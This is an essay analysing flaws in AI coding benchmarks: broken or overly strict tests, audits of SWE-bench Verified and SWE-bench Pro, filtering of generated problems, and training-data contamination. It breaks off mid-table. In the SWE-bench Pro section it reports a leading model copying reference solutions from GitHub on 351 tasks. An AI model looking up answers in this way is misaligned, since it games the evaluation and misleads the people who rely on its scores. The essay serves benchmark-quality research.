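The two reviews covered different things, so these figures don't show that AutoCodeBench has seven times UniCode's rate of broken problems. Zheng and colleagues measured the quality of their tests separately, on 80 existing problems, so a UniCode problem could count as valid even if one of its 50 tests expected a wrong answer. AutoCodeBench's reviewers, by contrast, found mismatches between tests and problem statements.

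AutoCodeBench also leaves more room for a mismatch because its tests depend on function names. A contest-style program reads an input and prints an output, so its functions can have any names. Chou and colleagues had also discarded every problem that a mid-sized model solved in all ten attempts. This removes mostly sound problems, which raises the share of broken ones among the rest.

The share of broken problems also depends on how strict the standard is. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents assemble coding tasks from past code changes. Three engineers rated a sample of 30 tasks, with one engineer per task, and found 15 good, 9 acceptable and 6 poor. The share of sound tasks is therefore 50%, or 80% if the acceptable ones are included.

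The engineers also rated 58 of the grader's verdicts on models' solutions. They called 40 correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. In all five wrong verdicts, the grader failed a solution to a task whose description left out details of the original change. The engineers could see the grader's reasoning while rating its verdicts, which may have made them more lenient.

### What goes wrong in a broken problem?

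Hidden tests are supposed to contain some surprises. Under the rule in *Relic* (2026), a benchmark may hide its test cases, but the problem statement must include every requirement they check. If the statement asks for a program that reads any valid JSON file, a JSON file with an unusual structure is a fair test. If it asks for a program that reads JSON and CSV files, a YAML file is an unfair test because the statement doesn't mention that format.

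Many requirements are harder to classify, because people leave out what they expect any reader to know. *TestJack* (2026) calls a requirement explicit if an auditor can quote the words that state it, and implicit otherwise. An implicit requirement does no harm when the writer and the solver share a background. Otherwise, the problem statement is ambiguous, and a solution may fail a test because of the statement rather than a mistake by the solver.

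For example, a problem might involve counting the longest strictly increasing subsequences in a list. In 3 1 2 2, the longest is 1 2, and it can end with either 2. The answer is 2 if subsequences at different positions count separately, and 1 if only different sequences of numbers count. Both readings are reasonable, so a problem statement that doesn't specify one is broken, however carefully the tests were made.

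Missing names and formats are easier to spot. Besides the `get_annotation` case, *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a task from Django, a web framework. The task is to stop a date field from crashing when someone submits an enormous year. The tests accept only the text `0-0-0`, which isn't in the task description. A repair that returns the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the tests.

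*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar fault in a task that tells the solver to use an application's folder name when no better name is available. Two of the tested agents did so and reported `Sample.app`, but the test expects `Sample` because the reference solution removes the `.app` ending.

In other cases, the tests check for fixes that the task description doesn't mention. One task from SymPy, a mathematics library, concerns a function called `nthroot_mod`, which looks for numbers whose nth power leaves a given remainder when divided by p. The only fault described is that the function misses the root 0. The original programmer had fixed this and two other faults in a single change, and the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described fault correctly but failed on the other two.

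Tests can fail a program for following good practice. In BaxBench, a benchmark for the security of web applications, some tests use values that the task never states, such as five-character passwords. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) points out that a program fails if it rejects such short passwords.

Other tests are too loose and accept wrong solutions. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, describes a task to rename the class `EnumMeta` to `EnumType`. A trial patch added one line that made `EnumType` a second name for the old class, and it passed all 20 tests without renaming anything. In another task, a property should be true only for imports that start with a dot. A patch that returned true for any module name containing a dot passed all 60 tests because none of them used a name like `foo.bar`.

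Some problems are impossible to solve. Suppose a model rewrites the subsequence problem to ask for *every* longest subsequence. The list of 63 pairs in the earlier example has 2^63 of them, so no program could print them all. Tasks from real software are more often impossible because of the machine that runs the tests. Dan and colleagues removed a task whose test needed a security program that wasn't installed. The test never ran, and the grading script counted that as a failure.

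Random output is another cause. If a reference solution picks one of several longest subsequences at random, the stored answer comes from only one run, and even the reference solution may fail the next time. Tests can be unpredictable too. In 16 of the tasks that Dan and colleagues removed, the grading script required every test in a file to pass, so an unreliable test unrelated to the task could fail a correct repair.

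### How OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified

Faults like these are common in benchmarks built from human projects, even after a careful review. In 2024, three experts checked each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI audited the 138 hard tasks described earlier, each of which o3 had attempted 64 times. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported.

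| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on one way of writing the solution | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for functions the description doesn't ask for | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| All | 59.4% | 82 |

OpenAI says in its summary that at least 59.4% of the tasks have tests that reject correct solutions. The breakdown clearly shows this for only 54.3% of the tasks, the total of its first two rows, because OpenAI doesn't describe the other seven faults.

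Starting with the tasks that a strong model fails is an efficient way to find tests that are too strict, but a poor way to find tests that are too loose, because a model passes those. The audit is therefore weak evidence of how many SWE-bench Verified tasks accept wrong repairs, and the 82 faulty tasks are a minimum for the whole benchmark.

### Why do counts for SWE-bench Pro range from 15% to 66%?

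OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. For each of the 731 tasks in its public part, people wrote a description, a list of requirements and the names of new functions, which should have prevented many of the earlier faults. In July 2026, after a second audit, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and it withdrew the recommendation.

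The audit began with an automatic filter that flagged 286 suspicious tasks based on their instructions, tests and models' attempts. These tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran the tests, explored the project's code and studied why models had failed, repeating this several times for each task before a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and had to form their own opinion from the statement, tests and reference solution before they could see the filter's analysis.

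The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks broken, and the engineers judged 249 broken. The biggest difference was over loose tests, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so the totals leave out any faults the filter missed. But engineers who see only suspicious tasks may also be more likely to find something wrong.

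Other people have checked the whole benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports one person's audit. Aggarwal and Hu used two language models as judges, and Dan and colleagues used both models and engineers.

| Who checked | Tasks reviewed | What they counted | Share of the 731 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the LessWrong post | All | Unsolvable tasks | 15–24% |
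| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | 286 suspicious tasks | Broken tasks | 27.4% |
| OpenAI, engineers | The same 286 | Broken tasks | 34.1% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | All | Tests that demand something unstated | 35% |
| Dan and colleagues | All | Tasks repaired or removed | 66% |

The 66% figure is much higher than the others because it includes 228 tasks in which Dan and colleagues changed only the grading setup or added a fact about the computer environment. Many of these changes made the script run only the relevant tests instead of the project's whole collection. This prevents crashes and timeouts, but the 228 tasks had not necessarily all been graded incorrectly before.

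In another 141 tasks, the main fault was that the problem statement left out a requirement, and in 15 the statement contradicted the tests. Together these make up 21% of the benchmark, which falls within the LessWrong author's range. Aggarwal and Hu's figure is higher partly because they asked whether *any* reasonable repair would fail, which is a stricter question.

Models can still pass some broken tasks. The best models had reached 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro by the time of OpenAI's audit. If 30% of the tasks were broken, those models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Loose tests would explain some of these passes, and a model can sometimes guess or remember a name that the task doesn't state.

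A model can also look up the answer. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model copied the reference solution from GitHub word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked its access to the site, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

### Can a language model find unstated requirements?

Expert reviews are slow, so Aggarwal and Hu tested whether models could do part of the work. Their judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read only the task description and the tests. Each judge had to imagine competent developers who know the project but haven't seen the tests or the original repair, then decide whether every correct repair they might write would pass. The judges rated each task on a four-point scale:

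1. The tests check what the description says, almost word for word.
2. The tests add only what a careful reader would infer.
3. The tests accept only one of several valid results, such as one exact error message.
4. The tests depend on how the original programmer wrote the repair.

A task counts as faulty only if both judges give it a 3 or 4.

To measure the judges' accuracy, Aggarwal and Hu collected tasks that people had already judged faulty or sound. The faulty ones were tasks that OpenAI had left out of SWE-bench Verified because all three reviewers thought the tests might reject valid solutions, and SWE-bench Pro tasks that another team had repaired. The sound ones were Verified tasks that all three reviewers had approved and that at least 90% of the top 30 agents had solved in different ways. Aggarwal and Hu refined their instructions to the judges on 138 of these tasks and kept the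 other 206 for the final test.

| Tasks in the final test | Number | Flagged by both judges |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty, from SWE-bench | 67 | 97% |
| Faulty, from SWE-bench Pro | 45 | 78% |
| All faulty tasks | 112 | 89% |
| Sound tasks | 94 | 4% |

Claude alone had the same detection and false-alarm rates as the pair, so the second judge added nothing here. GPT alone found slightly more of the faulty tasks but also flagged 18% of the sound ones. The wording of the instructions mattered more. When Aggarwal and Hu replaced them with a single paragraph, the share of faulty tasks found in the development set fell from 81% to 72%. Letting the judges see the original repair made no clear difference to accuracy.

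On the full benchmarks, the judges flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks (23%) and 258 of the 731 Pro tasks (35%). These counts include some false alarms and miss some real faults. If d is the share of faulty tasks that the judges detect and f is their false-alarm rate, the true share can be estimated as

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{flagged share} - f}{d - f}$$

This gives about 22% for Verified, so the errors nearly cancel. For Pro, the lower detection rate of 78% gives about 42%, but that estimate assumes the false-alarm rate from Verified, the only one of the two where Aggarwal and Hu could measure it.

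That rate may also be too optimistic for Verified. Nearly every top agent solved each of the sound tasks in the final test, while most uncertainty is about hard tasks. The judges flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 agents solved, compared with 5% of those that at least 90% of the agents solved. On average, 31% of the agents solved a flagged task and 88% solved an unflagged one. Perhaps the judges were just picking out hard tasks, although the gap in solve rates was still more than 50 points among tasks of similar difficulty.

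Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests on flagged tasks, then regraded 2,186 failed repairs, of which 61% passed. Any loosening will let some repairs through, so for comparison they also had the model loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged. Of the failed repairs on those tasks, only 29% passed.

The difference is good evidence that many of the agents had failed because of the unstated requirements. It is weaker evidence that all those repairs were correct, since a loosened test may accept a repair that is wrong in some other way. Claude had also been one of the judges, so it was removing requirements that it had probably already objected to.

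### Does a more detailed statement solve the problem?

How a problem statement was written affects which faults a benchmark has. SWE-bench Verified reuses text and tests that were written for other purposes. Solvers get a bug report that someone wrote to inform the project's programmers, and OpenAI notes that the tests, which came with the original fix, are meant to check that one change.

SWE-bench Pro adds requirements and function names to its task statements, yet the judges flagged more of its tasks than of SWE-bench Verified's. Of the flagged tasks, 45% on Pro had the most serious rating, compared with 33% on Verified. Pro's repairs often span several files, which probably gives the tests more details to depend on, and the longer statements help only if they cover those details.

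*FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents add features to a project in stages, had much better results. Its builders checked the first thing an agent's program got wrong in each of 60 stages. A current or earlier specification stated the missed requirement directly in 34 cases. The requirement followed from the specifications in 12 cases and from the agent's starting code in the other 14. None of these failures came from a requirement the agent couldn't have known about. With only 60 stages, the true rate of such failures could still be as high as 5%, and later failures in the same stages might have had other causes.

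Adding missing details to a problem statement can also give away too much. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) describes how benchmarks copy names, function declarations or requirements from the reference solution into the statement, which can reveal choices that the solver was supposed to make. One SWE-bench Pro task specified the block of code to change and the function containing it. AutoCodeBench's rules create the same tension by requiring a statement to name every function that the tests use without giving hints about the solution.

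When Dan and colleagues repaired SWE-bench Pro, their rule was that the instructions should state any behaviour the tests check, but not how the reference solution achieves it. In the task with the revealing instructions, the new version specifies only which error the program should report when decryption fails. They removed any task with a test that depended on how the original programmer wrote the code, because explaining the requirement would have given away the answer.

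They also tested the revised statements, which is a better check than asking reviewers for an opinion. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, wrote a solution from the revised statement. The revision stayed only if that solution passed the hidden tests. Passing shows that the statement is sufficient for at least one engineer, although another might read it differently. The process also took a lot of work, with 23 engineers spending 404 hours on the reviews and repairs.

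Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of the repaired benchmark's 642 tasks (99.4%), which suggests that most of the remaining failures on the old version came from faulty tasks. But Dan and colleagues had removed 89 tasks, and they had used the same model's failed attempts to decide which tasks to review. They were therefore more likely to find and fix faults that had stopped Claude Opus 5 than faults that affected only other models.

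## Are generated problems too easy or too much alike?

Checking a generated problem usually means having a model solve it, so hard problems are the most likely to fail the check. Suppose a model drafts 50 easy problems, 30 medium ones and 20 hard ones, and writes a correct solution for 95% of the easy ones, 60% of the medium ones and 15% of the hard ones. If the builder keeps only problems with correct solutions, about 69 remain, roughly 48 of them easy and 3 hard, so the share of hard problems falls from 20% to 4%. Builders can compensate by deleting easy problems, but that raises the share of broken problems.

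### How many drafts survive?

For InfoSynth, Garg and colleagues had GPT-4o write about 1,000 problems for each set and kept those whose solutions passed their tests.

| Set | Drafts | Kept | o4-mini's score on the set | o4-mini's score on the seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From MBPP, mixed difficulty | 1,002 | 539 (54%) | 70.1% | 70.1% |
| From MBPP, harder versions only | 1,007 | 219 (22%) | 62.6% | 70.1% |
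| From LeetCode, mixed difficulty | 997 | 163 (16%) | 48.5% | 38.6% |

The paper describes the smaller numbers as problems removed, but they must be the problems kept, because the scores are exact fractions of them (48.5% is 79 out of 163).

When GPT-4o had to write only harder versions, the share of drafts that were kept fell from 54% to 22%. The new LeetCode problems were easier than their seeds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 11 points higher on them, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 17 points higher. Difficulty may not explain the whole gap, because o4-mini's score of 38.6% on the seed problems is surprisingly low for LeetCode. Faulty tests or missing details in the seed collection could have lowered it.

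Garg and colleagues found that many of the problems the check removed came from repeated crossover, where GPT-4o combined problems that were already combinations. The model tended to deal with the conditions one at a time, so its solutions failed when the conditions affected one another. After a failure, it often corrected small details without reconsidering its method.

The check also removed problems with exact numerical answers, such as calculating a Delannoy number, the number of routes across a grid using steps right, up or diagonally. GPT-4o often wrote a correct program for these problems but put the wrong number in the test. AutoCodeBench avoids losing such problems by running the program to get the expected output. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their check favours problems with short chains of reasoning.

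They also found that sets with more rejected drafts were harder, and they suggest that the filter is part of the reason. A simpler explanation is that asking for harder problems lowers both the share of drafts that pass and the scores. The filter itself still removes problems that GPT-4o can't solve.

### Can a model write a problem that it can't solve?

In AutoCode, 4.2% of the generated problems were solvable but too hard for the model that wrote them. AutoCode can't use these problems automatically because it rejects any problem whose reference solution is wrong, and Zhou and colleagues say that telling them apart from unsolvable problems takes a lot of expert work.

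Their example shows why. Two restaurant chains are opening branches at the junctions of a road network with no loops. Neighbouring junctions can't have branches of different chains, and junctions two roads apart can't have branches of the same chain. Each chain needs at least one branch. The solver must place as many branches as possible and list every way that total can be divided between the chains.

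One of the sample cases has five junctions in a line, and its printed answer allows only three branches. This is wrong, because four fit without breaking either rule if one chain takes the first two junctions, the other takes the last two, and the middle one stays empty. The task is solvable, but someone would have to correct the sample before a benchmark could use the problem.

UniCode may contain more problems that are difficult for the model that helped write them, o4-mini. It takes its answers from several solvers, so a problem can stay in the benchmark even if o4-mini usually fails it. When Zheng and colleagues tested o4-mini on UniCode, it solved 66.1% of the problems with one attempt and 83.5% with ten, with no gain from the last two attempts. Some of the remaining 16.5% were probably not too hard for it, though, since some of UniCode's tests reject correct programs.

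### What did expert problem setters think?

Zhou and colleagues had top competitive programmers grade AutoCode's problems. The grades are cumulative, so a problem must meet every requirement up to its level:

| Level | Added requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | The problem has a solution within the limits |
| 2 | The reference solution's main idea is correct |
| 3 | Quality of at least 3 out of 5 |
| 4 | Quality of at least 4 |
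| 5 | The problem is new, even to experienced setters |
| 6 | Quality of 5, suitable for a major contest |

Only 3.2% of the problems were good enough for a top international contest. The paper says that 61.6% were good enough for training language models, but it also gives this share as "over 80%". The lower figure seems to cover all the graded problems, and the higher one only those that passed the comparison with brute-force solutions. That comparison removed 27% of the problems, and 61.6 out of the remaining 73 is 84%.

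Being good enough for training is also a fairly low standard. A problem rated 3 for quality is clear and solvable but may feel derivative or depend on obscure knowledge.

The paper also reports that 23% of the problems had novel or creative elements. This figure appears alongside "over 80%", so it is probably also a share of the problems that passed the check, which would be about 17% of the original set.

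The gains in difficulty suggest that many more problems were new in a weaker sense. As mentioned earlier, the average gain over the seed was 334 rating points, with 498 for novel problems and 108 for the rest. If x is the share of novel problems, then

$$498x + 108(1-x) = 334$$

which gives x = 0.58. The likely explanation is that the experts answered a separate question about novelty, which asked only whether they had seen a similar problem before. More than half of the problems could pass that test, while far fewer also contained an interesting idea.

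Codeforces uses Elo ratings, so the gap between a contestant's rating and a problem's rating gives the contestant's chance of solving it. A contestant with a 50% chance of solving the seed would have about a 13% chance on a problem 334 points harder, about 5% on one 498 points harder, and about 35% on one 108 points harder. These increases in difficulty are estimates, not contest results, and even a large increase doesn't make an easy seed hard. With an increase of 334 points, a seed rated 1200 becomes a problem rated about 1530, still well within the range that Zhou and colleagues call easy to medium.

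### Can a model pick out the good problems?

The correlation between o3's ratings and the experts' was only 0.07 for quality, as given earlier, and 0.11 for novelty. A builder who generated thousands of problems and kept the ones o3 rated highest would therefore do little better than choosing at random.

Difficulty was a better guide to quality. The experts' quality ratings correlated at up to 0.60 with a problem's difficulty and its gain over the seed, partly because the grading instructions reserve the top two quality scores for suitably challenging problems. When a model estimated the difficulty, the correlation fell to about 0.18, which is still higher than for o3's direct ratings but explains only about 3% of the variation in quality.

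These results are from 2025, and newer models may have better judgement. A benchmark builder can check this by having experts rate a sample without seeing the model's ratings.

### Why do generated problems resemble one another?

Models favour combinations of known techniques, which can be very simple. For example, UniCode includes a problem made from two seed problems. In one, the solver finds the smallest group that can complete a journey on which some people stay behind and others join. In the other, the solver chooses two separate stretches of a list so that their combined total is as large as possible.

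The new problem, "Chef's Grand Expedition", uses the list to recruit people for the journey. A larger group never does worse on this journey, so the solver can work out the two parts separately. The answer is the group size needed for the journey minus the largest possible number of recruits. The program is longer than the one for either seed, but it requires no new idea.

The combination also introduced an error. The original list problem guaranteed a list long enough for two stretches and the required gap between them. The new version relaxed that limit, so it allows a list with one number, which can't contain two separate stretches.

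The prompts used to generate problems can also make them more alike. UniCode prompts the model for problems with one correct answer, which makes grading easier but discourages constructive problems, a type that LiveCodeBench also leaves out. A benchmark can therefore lack an entire type of problem even if it covers many algorithms.

### How can a builder measure variety?

One way to check variety is to count topics. Zheng and colleagues sort UniCode's problems into 9 broad areas, 31 narrower ones and 161 skills. This helps a builder notice missing topics, but it is less useful for judging how well the benchmark covers each one. UniCode has 492 problems with one to three skills each, so a skill appears in only about three to nine problems on average.

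InfoSynth's entropy measure uses the same points as its novelty score. For N problems in d dimensions, Garg and colleagues estimate it as

$$H = d \times \text{average}\,(\ln r_i) + C$$

where $r_i$ is the distance from problem i to its k-th nearest neighbour in the set. C depends only on N, k and d, so it cancels out when two sets have the same size and settings. If every distance in a 10-dimensional set grows by 10%, the entropy rises by 10 × ln 1.1, or about 0.95. Larger sets have closer neighbours, so Garg and colleagues compare equal-sized samples.

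In tests on existing collections, the measure gave sensible results for large differences. A full set of LeetCode problems had higher entropy than MBPP, whose problems are simpler and more repetitive. Full collections also mostly scored higher than subsets on a single topic.

Diversity and novelty can also conflict. A hundred problems about the same unusual subject would be far from the seeds but close to one another, so they would score high on novelty and low on diversity. Garg and colleagues tried to improve both by keeping only the least similar versions of each problem. Their graphs show more diversity but less novelty, although they write that both improved.

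This selection also made the problems easier. In the set built from harder versions of MBPP problems, o4-mini's score rose from 62.6% to 72.4%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 56.6% to 66.0%. Garg and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's trouble writing problems that were both hard and unlike the seeds.

Changing a problem twice is another way to move it further from its seed. Zheng and colleagues made 68 new problems from a set of 132 that UniCode had already altered. Scores fell by another 7.9 points on average, but the drop ranged from 19.4 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 2.6 for o4-mini. The o4-mini drop amounts to fewer than two problems out of 68, so it could be chance. Each change could also introduce an error, which could lower scores without making the task harder.

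### How do builders remove easy problems?

UniCode drops problems that every baseline model solves. AutoCodeBench drops a problem if one weaker model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, solves it in all ten attempts. This removed 25.1% of the Python problems.

Ten successes in a row is a strict requirement. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the filter removes it with probability p^10. A problem that the model solves 99% of the time has a 90% chance of removal, while one it solves 80% of the time has only an 11% chance.

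The filter therefore works poorly in programming languages that the model doesn't write well. The model may have the right approach to an easy problem but make a syntax error in one attempt out of five, and the problem will usually stay in the benchmark. Chou and colleagues use this to explain why top models scored higher in some rare languages. Claude Opus 4 solved 40.3% of the Python problems but 80.3% of those in Elixir.

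Chou and colleagues had translated the Elixir problems from unused Python ones, so a weak filter is a plausible explanation for the gap. But the pattern isn't consistent, since Claude Opus 4 also solved 74.9% of the problems in C#, a popular language.

### What happens to the broken problems?

Broken problems survive a filter like this, because no model can reliably pass a test that rejects correct programs. Take 1,000 problems, of which 100 are broken. If the filter removes 700 easy, sound problems, 300 remain and 100 of them are broken. The broken share has risen from 10% to 33% without any new errors. In general, if b is the original broken share and d is the share of problems removed, all of them sound, then

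$$\text{new broken share} = \frac{b}{1-d}$$

This also changes what a score means. If no model can pass the broken problems, a model that solves every sound one scores 90% before the filter and 67% after it. That drop could be mistaken for evidence of a harder benchmark, when it comes entirely from the larger share of broken problems.

Chou and colleagues measured scores at each stage on a sample of 3,600 problems in six languages. The critic in the last column is the model that checks for conflicts between problem statements and tests.

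| Model | Before filtering | After removing easy problems | After the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.4% | 31.6% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.9% | 28.7% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47.1% | 25.7% | 31.6% |
| o3 | 46.4% | 28.1% | 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 39.9% | 17.1% | 22.0% |

Scores fell by 18 to 23 points after the filter removed the easy problems, and they rose only part of the way back after the critic's review. These changes give a rough idea of how many problems each step removed. The filter must have removed at least 29% of the sample to lower Gemini 2.5 Pro's score as much as it did, even if the model had solved every easy problem. The critic must have removed at least 22% of the remaining problems to raise Qwen's score from 17.1% to 22.0%, even if Qwen had failed every problem the critic removed.

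The human review described earlier covered the same six languages and found that 12.4% of the finished problems were invalid. If the filter removed only sound problems and the critic only broken ones, then 100 drafts would have changed roughly as follows:

| Stage | Problems left | Broken | Broken share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 100 | 23 | 23% |
| After removing easy problems | 71 | 23 | 32% |
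| After the critic | 55 | 7 | 12% |

The critic probably also removed some sound but difficult problems, which would make the first two shares of broken problems too high. Still, having both filters matters more than their order, because by this estimate nearly a third of the problems left after the difficulty filter could have been broken without the critic.

Broken problems can also distort a benchmark's difficulty labels. AutoCodeBench labels a problem "hard" if DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite fails it all ten times, and 2,428 of the 3,920 problems have this label. If 12.4% of the benchmark's problems were broken and all of them were labelled hard, they would make up a fifth of the hard group.

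### Are the unsolved problems really hard?

AutoCodeBench seems to contain many difficult problems. In the six reviewed languages, the more than 30 tested models together solved 66.9% of the problems, while the annotators accepted 87.6%. So at least 20.7% of the problems appeared valid, but no model solved them. Some may have faults that the annotators missed, since checking a test against a statement is easier than solving the problem. Even so, the gap is large enough to show that generated problems weren't all easy for the models of 2025.

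Chou and colleagues also made a smaller version, AutoCodeBench-Lite. They removed every problem with fewer than two successful solutions from the tested models, then took 1,586 of the remaining problems that the fewest models had solved. The smaller version separates strong and weak models more clearly. Claude Opus 4 scored 52.4% on the full benchmark and 64.5% on the Lite version, while a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, scored about 11% on both.

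Requiring two solutions removes most problems with impossible tests, but it also removes the sound problems that no model could solve in 2025, which would be the most useful for testing a stronger model later. To keep these sound problems, a builder needs evidence that doesn't depend on the tested models, such as a human expert's solution.

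## Is a generated problem really new to the model that is tested on it?

A model can't have seen the exact text of a problem generated after its training ended, but it may already know the solution. The same program solves the weather-station problem and the subsequence problem, but it becomes wrong if "non-decreasing" is changed to "strictly increasing". A retold problem therefore tests whether a model can recognize a familiar task in new wording. If the task itself has changed, the model has to adapt or replace the solution it knows.

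### How often do training data contain an equivalent problem?

Spiesberger and colleagues use the term *soft contamination* for training data that contain a reworded equivalent of a benchmark problem. In a February 2026 study, they searched about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's training data, which included a 1% sample of the pretraining text and all the data from later training. They converted the texts and the benchmark problems into points in space, as InfoSynth does, and looked for the training texts closest to each problem. Gemini 3 Flash judged up to 100 of these from each of five datasets, and Gemini 3 Pro checked the pairs Flash flagged.

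They found equivalents for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of 468 Codeforces problems. The MBPP result isn't surprising, because MBPP includes common exercises such as flattening a nested list.

The Codeforces figure is less certain. The judges looked at up to 500 texts per problem, and one false alarm was enough to count a problem as contaminated. If they wrongly flagged just 0.3% of the texts, the share of problems with at least one false match would be

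$$1 - 0.997^{500} = 0.78$$

The researchers checked the first judge on only 190 hand-labelled pairs, too few to rule out such a low error rate. They call their figures lower bounds because the judge missed some real matches and the search covered little of the pretraining text. A safer figure is 28.4%, the share of Codeforces problems with an equivalent among the closest matches alone. A false-alarm rate of 0.3% could explain very little of that.

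The full results of their MBPP training experiment show what equivalents do to scores.

| Training data | Score on that half | Score on the other half | Score on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 46.4% | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Equivalent problems | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| Similar texts that aren't equivalent | – | 48.8% | 53.1% |

The paper's introduction lists these gains in a confusing order, so the 9-point and 2-point gains are easy to swap.

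Training on exact copies mainly taught the model the answers to the copied problems. Training on the equivalents seems to have taught it something more general, since its HumanEval score rose by almost 12 points. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, had written the equivalents with new solutions and a comment above each line, so they may have simply taught the model to program better. Each score also has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the 7-point gain on the other half could be chance.

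### What happens when the original problems leak?

Chen and colleagues tested DyCodeEval by training small models on leaked benchmark problems. They compared scores on the originals with scores on retold versions that kept the same solutions. A model got either three attempts at each original or one attempt at each of three retellings, and one success in three counted as solving the problem.

| Model | Originals, before and after the leak | Retold versions, before and after the leak |
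|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22% → 82% | 17% → 13% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35% → 88% | 31% → 24% |

The leak raised scores on the original problems by 60 and 53 points but gave no advantage on the retold versions. The models could repeat an answer when given the familiar text but didn't apply it to the same task in a new story.

Scores on the retold versions also fell, probably because the narrow training damaged the models' general ability. With ten attempts, the larger model's score on these versions fell from 43% to 29%. Retelling therefore removed the false gain from the leak but didn't recover the score the model would have had without the leak.

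DyCodeEval's result may not apply to other models or kinds of training. Yang and colleagues greatly raised a model's score on HumanEval by training it on rephrased versions of the problems, so knowledge can carry over from one wording to another. However, they used a larger model and trained on altered copies rather than the originals, and DyCodeEval's retellings change more of the text. DyCodeEval's experiment also doesn't show how a model trained on several retellings of each problem would perform on a new retelling.

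Retelling can also lower the scores of models that nobody deliberately contaminated. With three attempts, CodeLlama 13B scored 48% on the originals and 37% on the retold versions. In a manual check, 95% of DyCodeEval's retellings were consistent with the originals. If the other 5% were impossible to solve, that would explain only about 2 of the 11 points. Memorization could explain some of the rest, but some retellings also included confusing extra information, which could have made them harder to understand.

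A lower score after rewriting is therefore weak evidence of contamination without a clean model for comparison. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, made that comparison for 20 ways of rewriting questions, using ten models and five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They measured two things:

- *Fidelity* is the share of questions on which a clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after rewriting.
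- *Resistance* is the share of rewritten questions on which a model's result stays the same after it trains on the originals.

Counting question by question matters because equal totals can come from different questions. The results below are for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, after heavy training on its original questions.

| Change to the questions | Fidelity | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
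| None | 100% | 85.2% |
| Synonyms | 93.5% | 85.9% |
| Six kinds of rewriting combined | 68.6% | 88.9% |
| New questions that require analysis | 66.6% | 96.4% |

No method that preserved the questions' meaning was significantly more resistant to leaks on all five benchmarks than leaving them unchanged. Asking new questions worked much better on the two benchmarks where Sun and colleagues tried it, but those questions no longer measured the same thing. Coding benchmarks could behave differently, since a program is harder to memorize than the letter of a multiple-choice answer. But they face the same trade-off, because changing a problem so that it needs a new solution protects better against leaks but makes the new score harder to compare with the old one.

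### Why do scores fall when the solution changes?

Zheng and colleagues made 132 new problems from early LiveCodeBench problems and found that scores fell by an average of 31.2%, which probably means percentage points. They think the models had relied on memorized solutions. Their strongest evidence is cases where a model solved the original problem instead of the new one. In one case, the model treated the new problem as a familiar palindrome task, used the standard shortcut and ignored the new conditions. In others, the model used a method that was fast enough for the original problem but too slow for the new problem's larger inputs.

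These are only examples, so they don't show how much of the drop such mistakes caused. A builder could measure this by running the seed problem's solution on the new tests. If a failed program gives the same wrong outputs as the seed solution, the model probably solved the seed problem instead. For example, an answer of 2 for the list 3 1 2 2 suggests that the program still looks for a strictly increasing subsequence.

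The choice of seed problems probably made the drop larger. Zheng and colleagues started with problems on which models had "previously excelled", which were likely to be unusually easy for the models or already in their training data. Models could score lower even on new problems of equal difficulty, so the 31.2% drop isn't an estimate of how much memorization inflates scores on LiveCodeBench as a whole.

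#### Are the new problems just harder?

Several of UniCode's changes are meant to make a problem harder. A larger input may require a faster algorithm, and joining two tasks creates more opportunities for mistakes. Scores fell most on the joined and multi-step problems, as they would if those problems were harder.

AutoCode's problems are harder than their seeds, on average by enough to cut a contestant's chance of success from 50% to about 13%. Difficulty alone would therefore cause a larger drop than UniCode's, without any memorization.

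Changing a problem a second time affected scores much less. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the first change had already removed most of the benefit of memorization. But the first drop also came partly from choosing seed problems that models did well on, and models that scored low after the first change had fewer points left to lose.

In *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the difficulty constant. GPT-5 changed one piece of logic in each reference solution and wrote a matching task with nearly the same wording as the original. Four programmers then compared the old and new tasks. They judged the difficulty to be similar in 91% of the pairs from MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests, and 79% of the pairs from BigCodeBench, a harder benchmark. In the remaining pairs, the new task was about as likely to be easier as harder.

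| Change | Average relative drop, MBPP+ | Average relative drop, BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
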